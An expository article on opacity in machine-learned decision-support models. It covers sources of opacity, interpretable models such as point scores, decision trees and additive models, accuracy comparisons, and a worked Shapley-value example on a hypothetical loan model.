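# Explaining and managing opacity in machine-learned decision-support models

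## What opacity is, whom it affects and what can be done about it

A decision-support model is a computer model whose output is used as advice or as an input to a decision. Hospitals use such models to predict whether a patient's kidneys will fail, banks use them to score loan applicants, and public agencies use them to assess claims for benefits. The output can be a yes or no, a probability or a recommendation. Often the people who deal with the model cannot find out how or why it produced a given output. This is called opacity, and an opaque system is usually called a "black box".

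Opacity matters because people act on a model's output. A doctor has to choose whether to follow a warning, and a person whom a bank has turned down may want to show that the bank made a mistake. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes two positions a doctor can be in. A model that serves as a second reader of mammograms performs about as well as the clinician, who can form an independent opinion of the same image. A model that predicts kidney failure from health records does far better than the clinician, because it combines more predictors than a person can weigh. The second model's advice is more useful, but the clinician has less to check it against.

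### Learning a model from data

A learned model's rules are derived from data, not written by hand. For example, a hypothetical lender wants to predict which applicants will default, meaning fail to repay. It records whether each applicant has a low income, has high debt, and has missed payments before. The model uses these facts to estimate the probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan when the estimate is above 20%.

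To build the model, the lender gathers the records of past borrowers, whose outcomes it knows. A training program starts from a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It estimates each borrower's outcome, compares the estimates with what happened, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, often repeating this cycle many thousands of times. Let x stand for the facts about a borrower, y for the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and f(x) for the model's estimate. The program searches for the parameters that minimize the average of L(f(x), y) over the borrowers in the training data, where L is a penalty that grows with the gap between estimate and outcome. Finally, the builders test the model on borrowers whose records they kept out of the training.

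This procedure neither favours formulas that a person can follow nor separates causes from coincidences. If past borrowers who applied on a Monday happened to default more often, and the lender had recorded the weekday, the formula could include the weekday. The lender's staff, by contrast, chose the 20% cutoff themselves. It is opaque to an applicant who does not know it, but the lender could fix this by stating the cutoff in one printed sentence.

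Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant, so this lender could print its entire model as a table of eight rows, whatever formula the model uses. With thirty such facts, the table would need more than a billion rows. A real lender would probably also record income and debt as amounts, and no table could list every possible amount.

### Opacity to whom, and about what

The most often cited definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. These are roughly the parts that bear on whether the person is justified in accepting the result. The process is essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know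 them all. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to retrace.

On this account, whether a model is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. The same loan model can be opaque to the applicant and clear to the engineer who built it. It can also become opaque to that engineer after a round of changes, a problem that Hatherley (2025) calls "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking*.

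The definition specifies a person, X, and a time, but it should also specify what X wants to find out, because nobody can tell which elements are relevant without knowing that. Humphreys left open what counts as relevant. He noted that it depends on the kind of process, and that a step in a mathematical proof may matter to one reader and be too trivial to mention for another. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, attributes this variation to what people know about a model and what they want from it, and adds that in many cases no general standard of relevance exists.

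Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* illustrates how much a model's opacity depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Computer scientists treat the decision tree, a chain of if-then rules, as a standard example of a transparent model, and the deep neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple units, as a standard black box. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease will probably find the two equally opaque, because neither contains the mechanism. Researchers who study human vision may even find the network more transparent, since it shows how something built a little like a brain could perform the task. Similarly, the lender's eight-row table shows an applicant why the lender refused the loan, but it doesn't show an economist why missed payments go together with default.

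Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, finds that Humphreys's notion fits some forms of machine learning but explains only part of what scientists complain about. They also struggle because they lack informative descriptions of models at a higher level than the parameters. This criticism seems right. An engineer may have every parameter of a neural network on file, and so in one sense know all its elements, but still have no idea why it rates one applicant above another. Beisbart leaves open whether to use "opacity" as a broad term for all such difficulties or reserve it for one of them. Practical work needs the broad sense, because a loan officer who cannot make sense of a score has the same problem whichever philosophical diagnosis is correct. Opacity in this practical sense is a particular person's inability to know how or why a model produces its outputs.

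It helps to ask early how many people share that inability. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025), which also treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, uses this question to distinguish three grades. Opacity is "shallow" when the affected people don't know how a decision was made but the institution could find out, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". It is "standard" when the experts don't know either, and "deep" when no effort by the experts could ever change that. A bank can end shallow opacity by deciding to, but it can't end standard or deep opacity that way.

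### Where opacity comes from

In a 2016 analysis on which most later work builds, Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: concealment, lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a learning program optimises in many dimensions and how people reason.

The simplest kind of opacity is concealment, where a lender could disclose how it scores applicants but does not. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity and examine the two usual excuses for it, trade secrecy and the fear that applicants will "game" a system they understand. They grant that both concerns are sometimes real, but argue that outsiders should not accept these excuses without scrutiny because the same secrecy can hide bias or shoddy work.

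Even if the lender published everything, including the program code, little would change for most applicants, because they cannot read code. Burrell called this technical illiteracy, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) extends the idea to practical human limits in general. A system may be understandable in principle but not in practice, because its training data are too large and its internal connections too numerous for even skilled readers to go through in the time they have.

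The mismatch remains even when nobody hides anything and everyone is competent. People explain decisions by naming a few factors and how much each contributed. In a model trained on hundreds of inputs, the effect of debt may depend on income, the effect of income on the length of the credit history, and so on through thousands of combinations. When effects depend on each other like this, no statement of the form "high debt adds this much to the risk" is true for all applicants.

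Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Publishing a model's ten million parameters ends the secrecy but does not make the model easier to understand. Institutions also have a motive to blame complexity rather than secrecy, because complexity seems to be nobody's fault. Cofone and Strandburg argue, however, that the decision-maker's choice of algorithm controls how much technical opacity there is, and that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse. If they are right, whoever chose the model is answerable for its technical opacity too.

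When opacity comes from this mismatch, it can affect a model's inference, its training or both. Inference opacity means that experts who inspect the finished model cannot explain why it gives a particular output for a particular input. Training opacity means that they cannot explain how the training data led to the model's parameters. For example, a lender might count how often borrowers with each of a million characteristics defaulted, then combine the counts that apply to a given applicant. The training is clear because anyone with the records can recompute any of the counts, but the predictions are opaque because nobody can survey a million counts at once. Large neural networks usually have both kinds of opacity. Their training adjusts the parameters in small steps, batch by batch, and the same records in a different order can produce a different network.

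Facchini and Termine describe four reasons why training data can be inaccessible. The builders may withhold the data. There may be too much of it to check. It may come from an open environment such as the web, where nobody can establish afterwards what was included. Or preparing it for training may have turned it into numbers that people can no longer interpret, often irreversibly. A loan applicant who wonders why they were refused faces inference opacity. If they also suspect that the model was trained on records skewed against people like them, they face opacity of the training data as well, and an explanation of the individual decision will not settle that suspicion.

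### Three responses and their tests

When a model is opaque to a particular person on a particular question, an institution can resolve the opacity, partially mitigate it or manage it. Reports on real systems often don't distinguish between these three outcomes, so each needs a test that an outsider could apply.

An institution has resolved the opacity when the person concerned can answer the question from the model itself. The institution can test this by giving the loan officer the model and an application, asking why the estimate is above 20%, and checking whether the officer can answer correctly without a second program or a specialist. With the eight-row table, the officer would find the applicant's row, compare it with the row that differs only in missed payments, and see at once how much the missed payments matter. Even a clear summary of a complicated model would fail this test, because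 the summary could be wrong about the model and the officer would have no way to notice.

Partial mitigation means that some questions get answers with a known error rate while others stay unanswered. Suppose the lender switches to a neural network with a hundred inputs and uses a separate program to name the main factor behind each refusal. A validator, a specialist who tests the model independently of its builders, compares the program's explanations with the network's actual behaviour and finds that one in twenty names the wrong factor. Without the validator's work, the lender would not know how many of the explanations were false, and providing them would not count as mitigation. Partial mitigation therefore requires both a list of the questions that get answers and a measured error rate for those answers.

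Managing opacity means limiting the harm it could cause while the model remains unexplained. A lender may be unable to explain why the network gives one applicant a 24% risk of default and a very similar applicant 17%. It can still have an officer review every refusal close to the cutoff, compare predicted with actual defaults each month, and return to its old scoring method if the gap exceeds a preset threshold. To pass the test, the lender must be able to state what remains unexplained, what harm could result, the limit on that harm, and the name of the person who acts when the limit is reached. A general promise of human oversight fails because it sets no such limit. Whether anyone should rely on an unexplained model even under these conditions is a separate dispute.

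Each outcome applies to a particular question about a model, so a single model can have all three. The lender may have resolved the opacity behind the officer's question about the cutoff, partially mitigated it for the applicant's question about reasons, and only managed it for the validator's question about how the network will behave in a recession.

These three names are a working convention, and the closest published schemes use different distinctions. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes LoBOX, a three-stage framework: reduce accidental opacity, bound irreducible opacity, and delegate trust to institutions that oversee the system. The stages look similar to the three named here, but they are based on the causes of opacity. "Accidental" opacity comes from avoidable conditions such as a poor interface, missing documentation or institutional secrecy,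 while "per se" opacity comes from the complexity of the model, which even experts cannot understand.

Sorting opacity by cause does not settle what an institution can do about it. Secrecy fits poorly under "accidental" opacity, since Cofone and Strandburg regard it as a possible strategy. Per se opacity may also be avoidable, if a simpler model would have been adequate. Herrera and Calderón connect opacity about training with the accidental kind, but documentation cannot explain why training on the same records in a different order would have produced a different network.

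Herrera and Calderón's own illustrations are easier to judge by outcome. In one, a welfare agency sends automatic rejections without reasons, and an audit finds unclear wording, missing documentation and no route of appeal. The agency then adds specific reasons, references to the rules and a way to appeal. This can resolve the opacity for an applicant who wants to know which rule they failed, provided the stated reasons are the ones the algorithm applied. In the other, a hospital uses a network that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays and that its developers cannot interpret. The hospital restricts what the system may do alone, documents every diagnostic decision and lets patients consult a human expert. These measures manage the opacity, but incompletely, because the illustration includes no limit on missed abnormalities beyond which the hospital would withdraw the system. The idea of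 managing opacity that cannot be removed has spread to other kinds of model. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation for large language models, adopts Herrera and Calderón's view under the heading of residual opacity.

Grote sorts "opacity amelioration strategies" into three methods. The first is interpretability by design, which means building a model whose workings people can follow. The second is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate technique to account for a finished model's output. The third is reliabilism, the view that proof of accuracy and clinical benefit is enough, as it is for drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. These methods often correspond to resolving, mitigating and managing opacity, respectively, but they do not guarantee those outcomes. An interpretable model can be too long for a busy clinician to follow, and a post-hoc explanation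 of unknown accuracy does not mitigate opacity.

### Writing the list of questions

Opacity depends on the person and the question, so the practical work begins with a list of who needs explanations and what they need to know. The health-policy organisation PHG Foundation (2023) holds that an explainer needs to know at least what needs explaining and why somebody wants it explained, and that in healthcare different groups want different things explained for different reasons. An entry such as "make the model transparent" does not specify what to explain, to whom or why, so no one could tell when the work was finished.

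A usable entry begins with a person's role and the action they will take. For example, the officer will approve or refuse, and the applicant will accept the refusal or dispute it. The entry then gives the question in words that the person would use, with an example of an answer that would satisfy them. The author of the list also notes whether the obstacle is secrecy, missing knowledge or the model, and if it is the model, whether the obstacle lies in its training or its predictions. At the end of the work, the author fills in the last field with one of the three outcomes and the evidence for it. A question can come off the list if no answer to it would change what anybody does.

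For the lender, a first version with one question per audience might look like this.

| Audience | What they will do with the answer | Question | Where the answer has to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the loan officer) | Follow the estimate or override it | Does this estimate rest on factors that make sense for this applicant? | The single prediction |
| Affected person (the applicant) | Correct an error, or dispute the refusal | Which facts about me led you to refuse? | The single prediction and the 20% cutoff |
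| Validator | Approve the model, restrict it or reject it | Will it still predict default among applicants unlike past borrowers? | The training data, the learned formula and fresh tests |
| Regulator | Permit the practice, investigate it or order changes | Do you turn away people who would have repaid more often in some groups than in others? | The results across all applicants |

The officer wants to know when to disagree with the model. Grote describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where clinicians who do not know whether a model's predictors fit medical knowledge cannot tell when to override it, and where faulty algorithmic diagnoses do mislead clinicians. The answer must also be quick to read, because an officer with forty files on the desk cannot spend twenty minutes reading it.

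In Müller's view, applicants who ask why they were refused want a justification in terms of reasons, not merely a causal account of what the computer did. A correct description of the network's arithmetic would leave them unsatisfied, and reasonably so. Grote doubts that technical explanations of a model's output serve patients well, and would have the clinician or a consent form give general information about how the model functions. This approach suits a patient choosing a treatment with a doctor better than it suits a refused borrower, whose dispute is with the institution that would provide the information.

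The validator has to guard against models that perform well for the wrong reasons. Grote cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models were highly accurate, but many relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease. Testing their accuracy on similar images would not have revealed this, and their accuracy could drop sharply in a hospital that marks its X-rays differently. Similarly, the validator of a loan model has to look for features of past borrowers that were associated with default only under past conditions. This requires far more access than the applicant needs, possibly including the code and the training records.

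Cofone and Strandburg argue that such access should vary with the audience, so that auditors, expert agencies or a court under a protective order can see details that competitors and applicants do not. They also warn that these intermediaries may have interests of their own, and that reviewing the details takes knowledge of both data science and the relevant field, in this case lending.

The regulator's question is unusual because it can be answered without looking inside the model. It requires an error profile, which is Cofone and Strandburg's term for the distribution of error rates across groups. A lender can compile one for any model, from a table of eight rows to the most inscrutable network. Cofone and Strandburg propose that strong disparities should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker would have to rebut. They also treat a missing profile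 as a warning sign, because anyone who uses an algorithm for serious decisions should at least be able to supply one. This demand is hard to meet in lending, because the lender sees which of its borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it grants some of them loans anyway. Where true outcomes are missing, Cofone and Strandburg fall back on the distribution of decisions across groups. In lending, a regulator can observe this directly from who applied and who got a loan.

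## Removing opacity by building a model people can read

The loan officer, the applicant and the validator, unlike the regulator, need to know how the model works. The most direct way to show them is to use an interpretable model, which a person can follow from input to output. It needs no second program to explain it, so nobody has to check whether such a program's explanations are true.

Interpretable models work best on tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a borrower, and each column holds one fact about it. The main choices are point scores, short decision trees and additive models. Images need other methods, such as models that first detect named concepts in a picture.

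### Point scores and short trees

A point score gives each fact a whole number of points and adds them up. A hypothetical lender might give 3 points for a missed payment in the past year, 2 for debts above 40% of income and 1 for less than two years in the current job. A printed key turns the total into a risk of default, for example 14% for 3 points and 23% for 4. With a cutoff of 20%, the lender refuses anyone who has 4 points or more. An applicant with a missed payment and a new job can see that neither fact alone would have led to a refusal.

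This score is sparse, meaning that it uses only a few of the facts on record. To produce a sparse score, the training program minimises the average error plus a charge for every input it uses:

average of L(f(x), y) + λk

Here k is the number of inputs that get any points, and λ is the amount by which an input must reduce the average error to be included. A common shortcut called the lasso penalizes the total size of the weights instead, which pushes many of them to zero. Dropping inputs in this way often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the lasso and a linear model without the penalty.

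A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The standard training program picks the question that best separates defaulters from the rest, splits the records by the answer, and repeats the process within each group. The number of possible endpoints doubles with each level, so a tree six questions deep can have 64. Billa and colleagues allowed no more than six levels because deeper trees would usually have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

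The standard program never revises an early question, which can make the tree longer than necessary. A newer method, GOSDT, searches for the best small tree as a whole. In the same comparison, it produced much smaller trees with only slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train. The extra training time may be worth it when people need to read the tree quickly. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a study of injured children in emergency care, kept each set of rules under ten steps so that doctors could apply it on the spot.

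Even a short decision tree can mislead people about the reasons for a decision. Suppose a tree splits on income first and then, on both branches, leads to refusal for anyone who has missed a payment. The path for a refused low earner is "low income, missed payment", so an officer who read it out to the applicant would be citing income as a reason even though it made no difference to the refusal. *No silver bullet* argues, partly for this reason, that interpretable models, including decision trees, still need explaining.

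### Additive models

The point score above treats debts of 41% and 90% of income alike. A generalised additive model (GAM) avoids this by replacing the points with a curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

The d inputs are x1 to xd. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as default is its probability, p. The baseline b is the same for everyone. Each f is a shape function, a curve that turns one input's value into a contribution to the total. The link function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions can be added freely. For a probability, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the predicted risk between 0% and 100% whatever the total.

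Suppose b is −2, which corresponds to a risk of 12%. The loan officer finds the applicant's debt, say 40% of income, on the horizontal axis of the debt curve and reads the curve's height there, say 0.7. If the other inputs contribute nothing, the total is −1.3, a risk of 21%, and the lender refuses. A height of 0.7 doubles the odds of default for every applicant with that much debt, but the increase in percentage points depends on their other inputs. A very safe applicant, whose total without the debt would be −4, goes from a risk of 1.8% to only 3.6%.

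A validator reads the whole curve and looks for parts that make no sense, such as a sudden drop in risk at high debt. It helps to print the number of training records under each part of the curve. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) did this for their own additive model and found that some curves bent sharply where there were no records.

Statisticians have used GAMs since the 1980s, at first with smooth curves called splines. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used modern version, builds its curves from very small decision trees. All the curves start flat. The program takes the first input, uses that input alone to fit a small tree to the model's remaining errors, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. It repeats this for each input in turn, cycling through all of them many times. Because each tree uses only one input,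 all the trees for debt add up to a single curve for debt. Ordinary boosted tree models, such as those built with the popular programs XGBoost and LightGBM, also add up many trees, but each tree can mix several inputs, so the sum doesn't separate into one curve per input.

A purely additive model cannot make a missed payment count more for low earners than for high earners. To capture this, builders add terms for pairs of inputs, which they can draw as heat maps. Thirty inputs make 435 pairs, so the program has to choose a few. The usual method ranks pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, chose them using TabPFN instead. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on synthetic tables to predict new cases directly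 from a table of past ones. On 79 small datasets, the combinations found this way generally improved the EBM more than those chosen by the usual method. TabPFN is opaque, but it only suggests which terms to include and is not part of the finished model. The method can also suggest combinations of three inputs, which are much harder to draw.

### The asthma rule

The best-known example of what people can learn by reading such a model comes from pneumonia care. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no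 better than guessing.

Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for these patients, so the researchers asked them about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. In a 2017 talk, Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, explained that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and that hospitals often sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. The treatment brought their risk below that of other patients.

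The rule therefore predicted correctly for patients who would get the usual care. But the hospitals wanted to use the predictions to decide who got that care, and a model with this rule could have led them to send asthma patients home. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and its high accuracy on test records did not reveal this, because those patients had received the treatment too. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because of aggressive treatment. The researchers rejected the neural network and used logistic regression, in which they could find and change the asthma weight.

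*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairwise interactions. The model's accuracy was close to that of the best opaque methods, and it showed the asthma effect as a separate term that experts could inspect and edit. Setting that term to zero would rate asthma patients as average risk, which the doctors believed was still too low. The right value depends on how these patients would fare without the extra care, and as Caruana noted, collecting that data would be unethical. Reading the model revealed the problem, but the doctors had to explain and correct it.

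### The argument that simple models are usually good enough

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, generalised this lesson in an influential 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and readers can't tell which. People accept this because they think accuracy requires complexity. Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". She adds that builders who can read a model notice and fix faults in their data, which can make the model more accurate. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models.

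One of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. But rearrest is hard to predict from any such data, so a complex model could improve little on simple rules. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, by contrast, argues that interpretable methods cannot adequately model many real problems. This is compatible with Rudin's view, because she denies that a trade-off is inevitable, which leaves open how often one occurs.

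The Rashomon argument tries to say when to expect none. Its name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable error:

{f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

If this set is large, many different models predict about equally well, and a simple one is probably among them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves a version of this under certain assumptions. Roughly, if every complex model has a simple model close enough to it, then any sufficiently large region of good models contains at least one simple model. Nobody can list the whole set for a realistic problem, but the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin and colleagues, 2021) includes a rule of thumb for judging its size. If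 several very different training methods reach about the same accuracy, the set is probably large.

This argument is probabilistic, and it can fail if the outcome depends on a complicated combination of inputs, because all the accurate models may then be complicated. A large set of accurate models can also lead to predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same applicant. The applicant might appeal on those grounds.

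### Measured accuracy gaps

For several years the evidence mostly favoured Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off. Jia and colleagues compared six models on small regression datasets, and an EBM beat XGBoost, with an average rank of 2.26 against 3.30. Older readable models did worse, with linear regression at 4.33 and a single decision tree at 4.78. However, TabPFN ranked best, at 1.63.

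Foundation models have since widened the gap. The main public comparison is a benchmark of 51 datasets that its developers update as new methods appear. A tuned ensemble of LightGBM models ranked third in the first edition, *TabArena* (2025), but 25th of 99 in October 2026. The figures below come from the October leaderboard, as reported in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on another foundation model. Elo rates methods by wins and losses, as in chess, with a standard random forest (a large collection of decision trees) at 1,000 points. The last column shows how far each method's error is from that of the best method on each dataset, on average.

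| Method | Type | Elo | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned ensemble | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned ensemble | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model, tuned ensemble | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

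On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 105 points means that XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 65% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular's lead of 703 points corresponds to about 98%. The gap in average error between the EBM and XGBoost is fairly small, so choosing the readable EBM over XGBoost often means giving up little accuracy. The gap between the EBM and the best foundation models is much larger.

Results on a particular dataset can differ from the average over 51. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on a small diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828, a difference well within the variation between runs), but lower on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). Billa and colleagues found that how interpretable methods compared also depended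 on the data. EBMs clearly led when the task was to predict a number. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets they had only a slight advantage, and nothing the researchers measured about a dataset reliably predicted which method would perform best.

Accuracy on familiar data may also understate the value of a simple structure. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a whole region of cases from the training data and tested models on that region. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The median advantage was a moderate 0.12 in R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for. Two extreme datasets made the mean advantage twice as large. The researchers had excluded 18 of the original 40 datasets, mostly because neither model could predict the missing region at all. The results are encouraging for lenders who expect new kinds of applicant, but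 they aren't strong evidence yet.

Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce accuracy still stands, since an additive model does about as well as any other on many datasets. But it was safer in 2019 than it is now to assume that a simple model will be just as good on a new dataset. Researchers still understand little about how the new tabular foundation models compute predictions, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026). In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of known past outcomes, and lost no accuracy on 55 datasets. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted most towards an estimate, but not why they counted as similar, because the opaque part of the network determines that.

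### When a readable form leaves the model opaque

The most obvious obstacle to reading an interpretable model is its length. An additive model with 30 inputs and all their pairs has 465 charts, too many for a loan officer to read. A single chart can also be too complicated. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the charts of EBMs and similar models often have such irregular contours that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike restricted every pair to one simple hill-shaped form. On six datasets, this model was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GAMs with unrestricted pairs.

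A model's inputs can be opaque to the reader even when its curves are simple. Builders often combine raw facts into new columns before training, for example by compressing fifty spending categories into five numbers. An applicant learns nothing from a smooth curve for "component 3", or from one for a score that the lender buys from another company without knowing how it is calculated.

Correlated inputs are more likely to mislead readers because the charts still look clear. Suppose a lender records monthly income and monthly salary, which are almost always equal. A model that subtracts 2 risk points per unit of income and ignores salary makes nearly the same predictions as one that subtracts 5 for income and adds 3 for salary. The second model's salary chart would suggest that higher pay increases the risk of default. The data determine the sum of the two effects but barely constrain how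 the model splits that sum between income and salary. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared different GAM training methods on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records, and found that they could lead to different conclusions from the same data. A validator should therefore train the model several times, with different methods and samples, and distrust any curve whose shape keeps changing.

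Finally, the reader may not know enough about the subject. A programmer without medical knowledge could have read the asthma rule and seen nothing wrong with it. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from rules, warns that learned rules may reflect bias or measurement error, and that users shouldn't treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts have checked them. Because learned patterns may not be causal, an applicant can't tell from the debt chart whether paying off a loan would make them less likely to default.

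### Starting with the simple model

Because nobody can predict the gap on new data, an institution has to measure it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, gradually increasing complexity and comparing performance at each step. The lender could begin with a point score or a short tree, then fit an additive model, then add a few pairwise interactions. It should also fit boosted trees and a foundation model, even if it doesn't want to use them, to find out how much performance the simple model loses. All the models need the same training records, comparable tuning effort, and the same test records, which the builders have not used for anything else.

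Before looking at the results, the lender should decide how large a gap in its lending decisions would matter. For instance, it might require an opaque model to catch at least 20 more defaults per 10,000 applicants, with the same number of refusals. It then measures the gap and its uncertainty. A simple way to estimate the uncertainty is to draw a new sample of the same size from the test records, with repeats allowed, recalculate the gap, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for the gap. Retraining the models on different samples shows how much of the gap depends on the particular training records.

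If the whole range lies below 20, the lender keeps the simple model. If the range is 5 to 55, the lender doesn't know whether the gap matters and should keep the simple model while it collects more data. If the range is 30 to 60, there is a case for a more complex model, but the lender should first find out where the advantage comes from. One missing pair of inputs may account for most of it, and the simple model would still be readable with that pair added. The advantage may also come from a pattern like the asthma rule, which improves accuracy on past records but would do harm in use.

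If the gap remains after these checks, whoever proposes the opaque model should write down the reason for it, as some regulators already expect. The record should include the measured gap with its range, the simple models the builders tried, and the decisions that would improve. It should also list the questions from officers, applicants and validators that could be answered by reading the simple model but not the opaque one, because each of those will need a post-hoc explanation or some other safeguard.

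## Explaining single predictions from tabular data

A program can produce post-hoc explanations without access to the opaque model's internal workings. It changes some of the facts about an applicant, runs the model on each altered version and summarises how the estimates differ. The best-known methods for tabular data are SHAP, LIME, anchors and counterfactual explanations. Each summarises the estimates differently, so each is suited to a different question.

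The easiest way to see what a method leaves out is to try it on a model small enough to read. Suppose the lender's model gives these risks of default:

| Facts about the applicant | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 5% | Approve |
| Low income | 7% | Approve |
| High debt | 10% | Approve |
| Missed payments | 15% | Approve |
| Low income, high debt | 14% | Approve |
| Low income, missed payments | 17% | Approve |
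| High debt, missed payments | 38% | Refuse |
| All three | 42% | Refuse |

An applicant with all three facts wants to know why the lender refused.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each input a share of the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for setting the shares from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's risk and a baseline. If the baseline is the risk for a reference person with none of the three facts, the difference is 42 − 5 = 37 percentage points.

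To find the share of missed payments, start with the reference person, switch to the applicant's facts one at a time, and note how much the risk rises when the missed payments come in. The rise depends on which facts came earlier, so the calculation goes through every order:

| Order of switching | Risk before missed payments | Risk after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, income, debt | 5 | 15 | 10 |
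| Payments, debt, income | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Income, payments, debt | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Income, debt, payments | 14 | 42 | 28 |
| Debt, payments, income | 10 | 38 | 28 |
| Debt, income, payments | 14 | 42 | 28 |

The average rise is 114 / 6 = 19 points. The same procedure gives 15 points for debt and 3 for income, and 3 + 15 + 19 = 37.

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs came earlier:

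φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For missed payments, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only income or only debt, and 1/3 when S contains both, so the share is 10/3 + 10/6 + 28/6 + 28/3 = 19.

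Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of setting the shares meets all three of the following conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction. An input absent from the case must get a share of zero. If the lender changes the model so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's share must not fall. This result makes SHAP less arbitrary than its rivals, but it applies only after the analyst has decided what v(S) means.

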